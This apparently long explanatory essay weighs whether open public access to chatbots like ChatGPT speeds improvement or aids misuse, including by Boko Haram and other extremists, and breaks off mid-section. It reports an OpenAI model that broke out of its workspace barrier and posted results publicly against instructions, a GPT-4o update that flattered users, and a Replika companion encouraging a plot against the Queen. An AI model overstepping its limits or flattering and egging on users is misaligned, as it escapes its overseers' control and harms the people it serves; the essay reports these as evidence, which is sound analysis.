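# Open public access to frontier chatbots: faster improvement or greater misuse risk, including by extremists

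## What open access means and how the dispute began

A frontier chatbot is a chat service built on one of the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. All four companies provide open access, meaning that they offer their chatbots to the general public, free or nearly so, without vetting users. Some providers also allow unregistered use, in which a visitor can chat without signing in to an account. ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*.

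Supporters of open access argue that a large and varied public shows developers where a model fails, so better models arrive sooner. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing successive models and learning from their real use. Counter-terrorism specialists respond that a service open to everyone is also open to people planning violence. Both sides tend to conflate a company's decision about whether to release a chatbot to the public with its decision about whether users must sign up. Someone can support public release and still oppose dropping registration, and evidence on one decision may not apply to the other.

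### Levels of access

Providers grant access in degrees, which differ in how much the provider knows about the user and in what it can take away.

When someone uses a chatbot without registering, the provider sees the conversation, some technical data such as the browser and network, and usually a rough location. According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, the chatbot may use a person's general location to shape its answers. The provider doesn't have the user's name and has little to connect one visit with the next. It can end a session or require a login, but there is no account to close.

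A free account gives the provider more information. In early 2024 a new ChatGPT user had to supply an email address, a password, a full name and a birthday, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI Adds Free Instant ChatGPT Access for Everyone*. Tech.co's *You Can Now Use ChatGPT Without Logging In. Here's How* also lists a phone number. People could also sign in with a Google, Microsoft or Apple account, according to Tom's Guide's *You can use ChatGPT without an account* (2024). None of this proves who someone is or amounts to a formal identity check, but an account does join separate conversations into one record. It also records sign-ins. Since September 2026 ChatGPT users have been able to look up the time, location and device of each one, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A provider that finds misuse can close the account and, in serious cases, report its holder to the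 police.

A paid account requires billing details and usually gives access to a stronger model. In October 2026 OpenAI gave free accounts and its $8-a-month Go plan GPT-6 Luna, while Plus, Pro and business subscribers got GPT-6 Sol. MacRumors (2026) reported that those subscribers began moving to GPT-6.2 Sol in late November. The provider can withdraw the stronger model without ending the basic service.

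A programming interface lets a developer's software send requests directly to the model. The provider knows the developer, who holds a key and pays the bill, but it may know nothing about the people who use the developer's product. The consultant Januschewsky (2026), in *ChatGPT kostenlos ohne Anmeldung*, describes such products called wrappers, which are websites and apps that offer another company's model under their own name. If the provider cancels the key, it cuts off the developer and all of those users.

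Under vetted access, the provider screens applicants before letting them use a model. OpenAI does this for GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model. Under its academic plan, the head of a US university lab applies on the lab's behalf, and members can use the model only after OpenAI approves them. Google reserves a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners, according to Built In London's *What Is Google Gemini?*. With vetted access, the provider knows the institution and its purpose, and can withdraw permission from a particular lab or partner.

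An open-weight model is a file that anyone with the hardware can download, run and change. OpenAI publishes a family of them called gpt-oss. The developer does not learn who runs a copy or what they ask it, and it cannot recall the file. Although no chatbot company controls this level of access, it matters to the dispute because a determined person could turn to these models, among other options, if chatbots were closed to the public.

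### The announcement of 1 April 2024

ChatGPT required an account from its launch in 2022 until 1 April 2024, when OpenAI dropped the requirement. OpenAI's *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024) says the change was meant to make AI available "to anyone curious about its capabilities". More than 100 million people in 185 countries were already using ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI planned to introduce the change gradually.

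Unregistered visitors got GPT-3.5, the older model that free accounts used. The stronger GPT-4 still required a $20-a-month subscription, and image generation still required an account. Microsoft's Bing Chat already worked without an account, as Tech.co pointed out, and Microsoft was offering GPT-4 for free.

OpenAI attached two conditions. It would block prompts and answers in more categories than it did for account holders, and it might use the conversations to improve its models unless the visitor switched that off. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, a short blog post written the same day, noted that the company gave no details of the extra blocking. A spokesperson later told the press that its purpose was to keep answers "appropriate for all age levels". The sign-up form had asked for a birthday, and without it the company could not tell an adult from a child. The spokesperson's explanation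 fits that change, but it is not evidence that OpenAI had terrorism in mind.

Commentators inferred from the announcement's sentence about training that dropping sign-up would speed up development, though the announcement did not say so. TechBriefly (2024) wrote that use without an account could accelerate ChatGPT's development because OpenAI could train on those requests too. Android Central's *You can now hop on ChatGPT without needing an account* said only that OpenAI would get more training data. Jason Alan Snyder, technology chief at the advertising agency Momentum Worldwide, said in a feature carried by BusinessGhana that a larger and more diverse user base would help OpenAI improve the chatbot, and might lead to "a more accurate and helpful AI".

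The inference is reasonable but incomplete, and none of the three offered any data. Account holders' conversations were already used for training by default. Dropping the sign-up form therefore helps only to the extent that it attracts people who would otherwise have stayed away, and only if the model learns something from their conversations that it had not learned from 100 million weekly users. Willison gave some support for the first condition, observing that a huge number of people had never tried a chatbot because creating an account was a nuisance, but nobody addressed whether the newcomers' conversations would add anything new.

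Open access also had a commercial explanation. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the period the "land grab phase of AI adoption", in which companies collect users first and work out how to make money from them later. OpenAI has since begun showing advertisements to people on free accounts, as Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes, so a bigger audience is commercially valuable whether or not it improves the model.

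Warnings came just as quickly. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is now available to everyone without an account* argued that abuse was now more likely because bad actors could use the service without identifying themselves. It also reported that OpenAI would monitor how people used the logged-out version and might add restrictions in response. Frank similarly warned that anonymity on the internet has "its risks", and doubted that OpenAI was the right body to regulate itself. These worries were general. The BusinessGhana feature gave mean-spirited content and scams as examples, and violent extremism did not come up.

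Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took the other side on privacy grounds. Mir argued that any reduction in the data a company collects is welcome, and added, "We wouldn't want Google to require accounts for search". The comparison is useful because it turns the dispute into a factual question about whether a chatbot gives a malicious person more help than a search engine does. If the help is about the same, it is hard to see why people should have to give their names to use one but not the other.

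### Unregistered use in late 2026

The big providers have moved in different directions since 2024. In March 2025 Google followed OpenAI and opened the web version of Gemini to people without a Google account (Android Authority, *Google quietly adds a low-commitment way to use Gemini*, 2025). In late August 2026 a Microsoft manager confirmed that the company would require all Copilot users to log in, although AI answers in its Bing search engine stayed open to everyone (Schwartz, *Microsoft Requiring Copilot Users To Login But Not For Copilot Search Answers*, 2026). The manager gave no reason, so the change does not show that Microsoft considered open access unsafe.

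In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* still listed Europe, apart from the United Kingdom, as excluded from login-free access. By late October, Januschewsky found Europe among the supported regions, though OpenAI may still ask for a login depending on a visitor's location or network.

| Service | Usable without an account? | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, in supported regions | Smaller model than account holders get, not named; one conversation at a time; no saved history, image creation or file uploads | OpenAI, Januschewsky |
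| Gemini | Depends on location and device | Mainly text; no choice of model, saved history, image generation or file uploads | Google |
| Copilot | No, since August 2026 | Copilot Search answers in Bing remain open | Schwartz |
| Claude | No | Free account required | Januschewsky |
| Mistral Vibe (formerly Le Chat) | No | Free account required | Januschewsky |
| Perplexity, AI Mode in Google Search | Yes | No account needed to get an answer | Januschewsky |
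| Proton Lumo | Yes | Proton promises to keep no logs and not to train on chats | Januschewsky |
| Duck.ai | Yes | Daily limit; model providers may not train on chats | Januschewsky |

The sources for the Gemini entry differ on whether it requires a sign-in. Januschewsky, who writes for readers in Austria, cites an October 2026 test in which it did. Google's terms, as they stood in August, allow some use without one. Both may be right, because Google's requirement depends on location and device.

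The logged-out page of OpenAI's *ChatGPT* carries a notice that people may review chats and that OpenAI may use them to improve its models. Visitors can refuse the training use, but the browser stores that choice, so it resets when they clear cookies or change devices. Most people leave default settings alone, so OpenAI probably keeps most of what unregistered visitors type.

Duck.ai, a service from the search company DuckDuckGo, passes questions on to other companies' models. DuckDuckGo first removes identifying data, and its contracts forbid the model makers to train on the chats and require them to delete stored data within 30 days. The April 2024 commentators linked unregistered access to training data for the developer, but Duck.ai gives the public that access without giving the model makers training data.

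In 2024, anonymous visitors got only GPT-3.5. In late 2026 they still get less than account holders, and much less than subscribers, but their smaller model is almost certainly far more capable than GPT-3.5 was. Any reassurance based on the free model being weak therefore has to be rechecked with every release. Visitors can also easily get more access by opening a free account, which has included unlimited text chats since August 2026, subject to what OpenAI calls "abuse guardrails".

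### Uplift, marginal risk and safeguards

Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with a chatbot than with the other means they have. To take a harmless example, suppose a home baker has a cake recipe for a 24-centimetre tin but owns only an 18-centimetre one. With a web search, the baker can find conversion tables and forum threads, but still has to work out that the smaller tin needs a little over half the batter, and then guess the baking time. A chatbot rewrites the whole recipe in seconds. If seven in ten bakers get a good cake with the search and nine in ten with the chatbot, the uplift is two in ten, because seven would have succeeded without the chatbot. Uplift also varies with the person, and a professional pastry cook would get almost none.

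Marginal risk is the risk an access decision adds beyond what would exist without it. A public release should be compared with a world that still has search engines, rival chatbots and open-weight models, while dropping registration should be compared with keeping the same chatbot behind a sign-up form. When OpenAI let people use GPT-3.5 without a login in April 2024, Microsoft was already offering a stronger model that way, so the change probably added little to what an anonymous person could find out.

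A chatbot might give dangerous people a great deal of uplift while the lack of a form adds almost no risk, because those people would have filled one in. Even if the uplift is modest, a form might still matter because it deters some of them or leaves a record that investigators can use.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful help. One kind is the refusal, in which the model declines a request as it was trained to do. Providers also run classifiers, separate models that label requests, answers or accounts as harmful or harmless. Refusals and many classifiers work on the text of a conversation, so they can protect against anonymous visitors as well as registered ones. In usage monitoring, the provider's automated systems and human reviewers check conversations and accounts for signs of misuse. This depends more on registration, because a reviewer with no account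 to follow sees each visit separately.

Two claims need testing. The first is that open access makes frontier chatbots improve faster than they would with a smaller or vetted group of users. The second is that open access makes people planning violence significantly more capable, despite safeguards. Each claim also has a narrower version about registration. For the first, it is that developers learn something from unregistered visitors that they do not learn from account holders. For the second, it is that requiring visitors to sign up would have stopped or exposed some of the dangerous ones.

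## How public use improves a chatbot

Public use improves a chatbot only if the provider keeps the conversations, finds some evidence in them about whether the answers were good, and trains a later version on that evidence, since the chatbot does not learn during a conversation. Much of what people type is never used for training, so the number of users is a poor guide to how much the model improves.

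### From a conversation to a new version

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease clause into a chatbot and asks what it means. The chatbot replies in legal language. The tenant writes "simpler, please", and the second answer is clear.

The provider first stores the conversation. OpenAI, for example, may use it for training unless the user has opted out. Software then removes names, phone numbers and other personal details, and filters discard conversations that would not improve the model or would make it worse.

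The provider also needs some sign of whether each answer was good. A rating is the clearest sign, but people seldom leave one. Han, Chen and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1 percent of its messages. Implicit signals, such as a tenant's request for a simpler answer, are far more common. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5 percent of the messages, the user was trying again with a correction, a clarification or some other feedback. Only 1.25 percent expressed satisfaction.

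Developers can use a follow-up like the tenant's to train a model. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its first answer in response to the user's complaint, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. After training on enough such pairs, a model should give the plain explanation the first time.

Most answers draw neither a rating nor a complaint, so developers train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would judge an answer. Han and colleagues built one from a million of the Meta chatbot's answers, each labelled by whether a user had left a heart. Because hearts were so rare, the team raised their share to 10 percent of the examples. The reward model estimates the chance that a new answer would earn a heart. Over ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts closely predicted the change in hearts from real users,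 with a correlation of 0.95.

The reward model then helps train the chatbot through reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Providers combine several scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules, and whether users like them. The company calls choosing the right set of signals a difficult question.

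Before releasing a new version to everyone, the provider usually runs an A/B test. It gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of users who still have the old one. OpenAI also has experienced staff try each version by hand and runs it through fixed sets of test questions.

When a chatbot fails in a way nobody foresaw, staff notice the failure in complaints or logs, write a test that reproduces it, adjust the training or the safeguards, and rerun the test on later versions. Providers also discover misuse through these logs.

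### What training on users' conversations achieves

Companies seldom publish their users' conversations, which is why so much outside research relies on WildChat. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered the public free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website between April 2023 and May 2024. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let the researchers collect and publish what they typed. The researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from 204,736 internet addresses. English made up 53 percent of the exchanges, compared with 78 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of similar size.

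A free service without registration attracted varied use, as supporters of open access would predict, but its users were not a cross-section of the public. The site ran on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and Zhao and colleagues warned that most visitors probably came from the IT community. They also suspected that anonymity drew people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that required registration. Of the user messages, 10.5 percent were marked as toxic by at least one of two automatic classifiers, and most of that material was sexual.

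*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) later compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat visitors resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Later additions to the collection also contained many near-identical prompts that looked automated. Removing a form evidently doesn't bring in ordinary beginners if the people who hear about the service are mostly enthusiasts.

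Zhao and colleagues also trained a small open model on the raw conversations. It scored 6.35 out of 10 on a standard chat test, compared with 6.13 and 6.26 for two other open models of the same size and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. The gain is small and hard to attribute to the public, because the conversations included ChatGPT's answers and the model was therefore partly trained to imitate a stronger one.

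In a better test, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies in the WildChat conversations with new ones written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. An AI judge then chose whether the user would have preferred Llama's answer or ChatGPT's original. Before training, Llama won 32.5 percent of the comparisons. After training on users' conversations with rewritten replies that ignored their feedback, it won 46.3 percent, and with rewrites that took the feedback into account, it won 52 percent. Less than a third of the improvement therefore came from users' feedback. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions, the feedback made almost no difference once scores were adjusted for answer length (35.2 percent against 34.7).

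In one of their comparisons, training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of material from ten people, so variety helps, at least at that scale. But this is weak evidence about the effect of growing from 100 million users to 120 million, when the provider already has more varied conversations than it can read.

Filtering had the largest effect of anything tested. Training raised the model's score with the AI judge by 23.4 points when low-quality rewrites were removed, but by only 2.5 points when they were left in. Raw conversations contain vague requests, harmful feedback and complaints that contradict the original question, so a provider that doubles its traffic without improving its filters may gain very little.

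The most impressive result, reported in *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), comes from a narrower setting, a tool that suggests code to developers at Tencent Cloud. Once a developer has finished with a passage, the system treats the code left on the screen as the correct answer and trains the model to suggest that code from the start. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Performance kept rising as the team added data, and the gains carried over to users outside the company.

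These developers were professionals who had to make the code work, and the system had access to their final code. A chatbot provider rarely has either advantage. The tenant may copy the explanation into an email, misunderstand it or close the window, and the provider will not know which.

### Public votes on Arena

Providers can also collect public feedback without opening their own chatbots to everyone. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by using the votes to give each one a strength score. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the first should win *a*/(*a* + *b*) of their contests. A model with strength 3 would beat one with strength 1 three times in four. The site chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank models that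 voters have never compared directly.

The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let a company enter an unreleased model under a false name. After the model receives at least 1,000 votes, Arena gives the company the results privately. Arena also shares conversation data to help the company improve the model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this system had favoured big companies and distorted the ranking. They combined records of two million contests and identified 27 unreleased versions that Meta had tested before launching Llama 4. OpenAI's models had received an estimated 20.4 percent of all the data, and Google's 19.2 percent. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score also benefits from luck. To show this, the team entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four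 other models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error on those two scores overlap. It estimated that picking the luckiest version adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. The critics had suggested a much larger gain, but their figure came from a simulation in which they chose how much the versions differed. They also reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for twenty in another. Arena's argument is stronger on this point. Neither side is neutral, and several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

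Singh and colleagues' training experiment is more useful for judging open access. They trained three copies of a small model, with Arena conversations making up 0, 30 and 70 percent of the examples. On 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons against Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. Training on Arena conversations made the model much better at answering Arena users' prompts but did not make it more knowledgeable. Arena objected that an AI had judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have voted.

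Singh and colleagues also found that removing exact and near duplicates from about 197,000 prompts eliminated 20 percent of them on average. A larger audience sends in more repeated questions as well as more new ones.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

People sometimes like answers that are bad for them, and a model trained on their ratings learns to give such answers. Han and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's chatbot on real users, who could respond to messages with a heart. A version whose training gave hearts a small weight received 9.7 percent more hearts than the ordinary version. Tripling the weight raised the gain to 28 percent, but the tone became noticeably more bubbly and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training pushed too far toward hearts, the model learned to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart at the end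 of a friendly conversation.

Users also rarely reward refusals, so the reward model gave lower scores to some correct refusals. Public feedback can therefore weaken a safeguard, and Meta had to rely on a separate safety score to offset this effect.

OpenAI had a more serious version of the problem after it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

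Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Its usual tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new version, so OpenAI followed the users' view over the testers' and launched it. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

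Supporters of open access can fairly point out that wide release exposed the fault within three days. But the ratings had helped to cause it, and more participants in the A/B test would not have prevented it, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. A few attentive testers had noticed the fault, which did not show up in the ratings. OpenAI promised to give such testers' judgments more weight, to add tests for flattery, and to consider an extra trial phase for volunteers before some launches.

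### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

The episode also shows a second way that users help improve a model. Besides supplying training material, they run into problems that the developer did not think to look for. OpenAI bases its argument for iterative deployment mainly on the discovery of such problems.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company releases its systems to the public. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. In that case, early systems would offer little practice for handling it, and the sensible course would be to treat each one with great caution, so the company initially held back GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and infers that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. When a system is released, the developer learns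 about misuse, society has time to adapt, and people enjoy the benefits sooner.

The argument depends on each system resembling the last enough for lessons to carry over. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive. Iterative deployment, as OpenAI presents it, also does not commit the company to open access for every model. OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks could outweigh its benefits, in which case it might limit access to trusted users or release only the model's outputs.

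Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in that statement. Fortune (2025) reported his view that the statement inclines OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection is about the burden of proof, so one can agree that release teaches a developer a lot and still think the developer should have to show beforehand that the release is safe.

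OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) restates the case. OpenAI had built a model that could work alone for long periods and had let some of its staff use it under monitoring. In one trial, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier around its workspace, then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted such behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and retrained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, and then let staff use the model again.

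OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, and it was, but no member of the public took part. In this case, the most recent example in the company's own writing, a small, monitored group found serious failures before anyone else had access. The example supports learning from real use, but it gives no reason to think the users have to be the general public.

### How long a rare failure stays hidden

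A large public has one advantage over a small group of testers: it holds far more conversations, so rare failures appear sooner. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, testers who hold 10,000 conversations a day would wait an average of 1,000 days for it to appear. With 50 million public conversations a day, the average wait would be 4.8 hours. If unregistered visitors added another 20 percent, bringing the total to 60 million, it would fall to 4 hours.

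These times are averages, and there is a 37 percent chance that the failure still hasn't happened by then. To be 95 percent sure of at least one case, the developer has to wait three times as long, which is 14.4 hours without unregistered visitors and 12 hours with them. By either measure, going from testers to the public saves years, and adding unregistered visitors saves only another hour or two.

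The calculation is too generous because it treats the failure as discovered the moment it happens. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found a failure in 63 percent of them. In 79 percent of those cases the user gave no sign of it, and in only 12 percent the user's reaction made the problem plain. The rest were mixed. Often the user left. In other cases the user accepted a wrong answer that the chatbot had given with complete confidence.

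The 79 percent figure probably overstates how often users stay silent. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain about the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the silent share fell to 50 percent. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the same questions and found far fewer failures, but that trial used only single messages, so it can't show whether people complain more today.

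The next table applies two reporting rates to the invented failure. The first is the 12 percent from WildChat. The second is an assumed rate of one rating per thousand affected users, which is close to the rate of hearts on Meta's chatbot.

| Conversations per day | Average wait until it happens | Until a user visibly objects | Until a user leaves a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (testers) | 1,000 days | 23 years | 2,700 years |
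| 50 million (public) | 4.8 hours | 40 hours | 200 days |
| 60 million (with unregistered visitors) | 4 hours | 33 hours | 167 days |

A provider that had to wait 200 days for a rating would do better to search for the failure itself, even though the extra visitors would save it a month, as the last column shows. It could use an AI to read conversations whose users had not mentioned a problem, as Potts and Sudhof did. By reading more of the conversations it already has, it could easily gain more than the 20 percent that unregistered visitors would add.

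The table is also based on the assumption that unregistered visitors cause the same failures as account holders. Suppose a failure arises once in 10 million conversations with visitors, perhaps because they phrase questions in an unusual way, but once in 10 billion with account holders. The account holders' 50 million daily conversations would take 200 days to produce it, while the visitors' 10 million would take one day. If visitors asked only for recipes and football scores, however, they might never trigger a failure that mattered, and opening access to them would not shorten the wait.

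Some evidence suggests that new users differ from earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson followed Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of requests, while requests to write text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent. Individual users barely changed their habits, and most of the shift came from new users. This supports the general argument for a growing user base. But the dispute over sign-up requires comparing people who would refuse to register with people who joined late, which the study doesn't do.

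### How much progress depends on the public

Much of the recent improvement in AI models has come from training that doesn't require conversations with the public. Jin and colleagues, who want developers to learn more from users, acknowledge that training after the initial stage now depends mainly on questions with checkable answers and on examples and rankings from paid experts. Dong and colleagues attribute large gains in reasoning to training on checkable tasks. In this kind of training, a program tests whether the model's sum is right or its code runs, and the model can improve over millions of attempts without any user input.

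Synthetic data is another substitute. Jin and colleagues wanted to know whether feedback could improve reasoning but found no public dataset of real people correcting a model's mathematics, so they took 10,000 faulty solutions and simulated users who pointed out the wrong step without correcting it. Training on the resulting data raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent, which is good evidence that feedback helps, even when it is simulated.

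Companies also learn from their own staff. OpenAI's long-running model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, while it was still an internal system. Public use of the model therefore could not have contributed, although its predecessors may have improved through public use.

None of these works measures how much of a frontier model's progress comes from public conversations. These conversations probably contribute indirectly, because developers can use real questions to decide which tasks to build tests and synthetic data around. Singh and colleagues point out that a provider can use a small sample of Arena prompts to generate many similar ones. Providers therefore have a reason to want a sample of real use, which they could get from account holders or paid volunteers.

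On this evidence, public use probably helps most by improving how a chatbot answers and by exposing faults that no one predicted. It helps a model interpret vague requests, pitch explanations at the right level and detect when it has missed the point. People who use chatbots every day may care more about these improvements than about better mathematics. But the evidence that open access speeds up gains in capability is much weaker.

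### What a provider loses when a user has no history

When someone uses a chatbot without registering, the conversation still contains the question, the answer and any attempts to get a better one. If a user asks for a simpler explanation, the model can learn from that request without knowing who the user is. However, the provider can't learn from comparing the same user's conversations.

Part of that loss is personalisation. Jin and colleagues summarised each user's past conversations and gave the summary to the reward model, so it could favour the kind of answer that person tended to like. This raised the win rate for personalisation to 61 percent, from 52.7 percent with a reward model that had no information about the user. On the standard AlpacaEval test, where the model answers strangers, the two approaches scored 77.9 and 77 percent. A provider without user histories can therefore train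 a model that is almost as good in general, but worse at adapting to individuals.

Providers also want to know whether people come back. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Meta had to recognise the same person a week later to find this out. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. An unregistered visitor's rating can rarely help with that, since it records how the visitor felt about one answer at the time.

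Browser cookies fill some of the gap while they last. Microsoft used both logins and cookies to identify Copilot users. IP addresses are much less reliable, because they change and whole offices can share one. When Hicke and Tomlinson tried to track individuals in WildChat by IP address, they first had to discard 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, along with the 677,000 conversations from those addresses.

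## What extremists have used chatbots for

Extremists have used chatbots to make propaganda, talk about their plans, research targets and solve technical problems. There is now solid evidence of this, but much less evidence of what they gained. Most of the evidence of what they gained consists of questions that investigators found on a plotter's devices, or of fighters' memories. The questions show what a plotter wanted to know, but to estimate how much a chatbot helped, an investigator would also need to know what it answered, whether the answers were right, whether the plotter acted on them, and whether a search engine would have done just as well.

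### The routes to harm

Analysts have warned since at least 2018 that terrorists would misuse AI, as the terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke point out. Jonathan Hall, the barrister who reviews Britain's terrorism laws and reports to Parliament, gave an official warning in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025). He set out seven categories of harm that terrorists might cause with generative AI and asked whether existing law was adequate. The warnings from Hall and others cover five main routes to harm.

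**Propaganda** is the best-documented use. In 2023, Islamic State issued a guide to using generative AI securely, and in February 2024 a media group linked to al-Qaeda announced an AI workshop, according to ADF Magazine (2026), a US Africa Command publication. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors jihadist media, found supporters exploring AI for posters, music videos and audio versions of existing texts.

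AI clearly saves propagandists work, especially in translation. It is less clear that more propaganda produces more recruits, because readers have limited attention and many others are publishing AI-generated material too. A movement that claims religious authority may also lose standing with its followers if they learn that it used AI to write its message.

**Radicalisation in conversation** was, in Hall's judgment, the most difficult problem. A chatbot could do part of a recruiter's job by listening at any hour, agreeing with the user and encouraging them to go further. Hall wrote that terrorist chatbots already exist, "presented as fun and satirical models", and proposed banning programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred, according to the John O'Groat Journal. The ban would cover purpose-built chatbots but not general ones such as ChatGPT or Gemini. A general chatbot can still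 pose a milder form of the problem, as GPT-4o did in April 2025 when it flattered users and fuelled their anger.

The standard example predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and he later pleaded guilty to treason. He had discussed the plan with Sarai, an AI "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika, and its replies encouraged him. The idea was his own, though, and he had already applied for military and police jobs in the hope of getting near the royal family. Nobody knows whether he would have given up without the encouragement. Sarai was far less capable than a frontier chatbot, so restricting access to the strongest models would do little to prevent this kind of harm.

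**Research and target selection** involves finding out about a place, a person or a method. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, includes surveillance, target selection and basic bomb-making guidance in what she calls "operational assistance" (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, Washington Examiner, 2026). A chatbot can summarize scattered public information in seconds, but terrorists could already study a site from a laptop using maps, photographs and official websites. Chatbots also still invent facts, which could ruin a plan based on their answers.

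**Technical troubleshooting** is where a chatbot differs most from a search engine. Someone whose equipment has failed can describe the fault and get advice specific to it, then ask follow-up questions that a manual can't answer. Much of the evidence since July 2026 concerns this kind of help.

**New kinds of attack** cause the most alarm but have the least evidence behind them. Fortune reported in December 2025 that the US Department of Homeland Security's threat assessment for that year included the risk that militants would use AI to help produce biological or chemical weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) accepts that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier, but argues that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to such attacks. A group also needs materials and organisation, and it has to want to kill large numbers of people, which could alienate the local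 people it depends on for recruits and money. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in unconventional weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but has yet to demonstrate a serious ability to use them.

### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence about an active terrorist group comes from northeast Nigeria. On 10 July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study of Boko Haram whose title quotes a former commander. Juelich had conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist movement's two main factions, which are rivals. One faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, belongs to Islamic State's international network.

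The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, as Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. The Washington Examiner also gives 2025 and 2026, but Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The earlier dates are probably those of the events the interviewees described.

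Those events are mostly from 2024, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, but *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reported use as late as mid-2025. According to ADF Magazine, some of the interviewees were technical experts or mid-level commanders whose involvement ended in 2024. They could not have witnessed the 2025 use, so accounts of it must have come from other interviewees or at second hand.

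#### What the fighters asked

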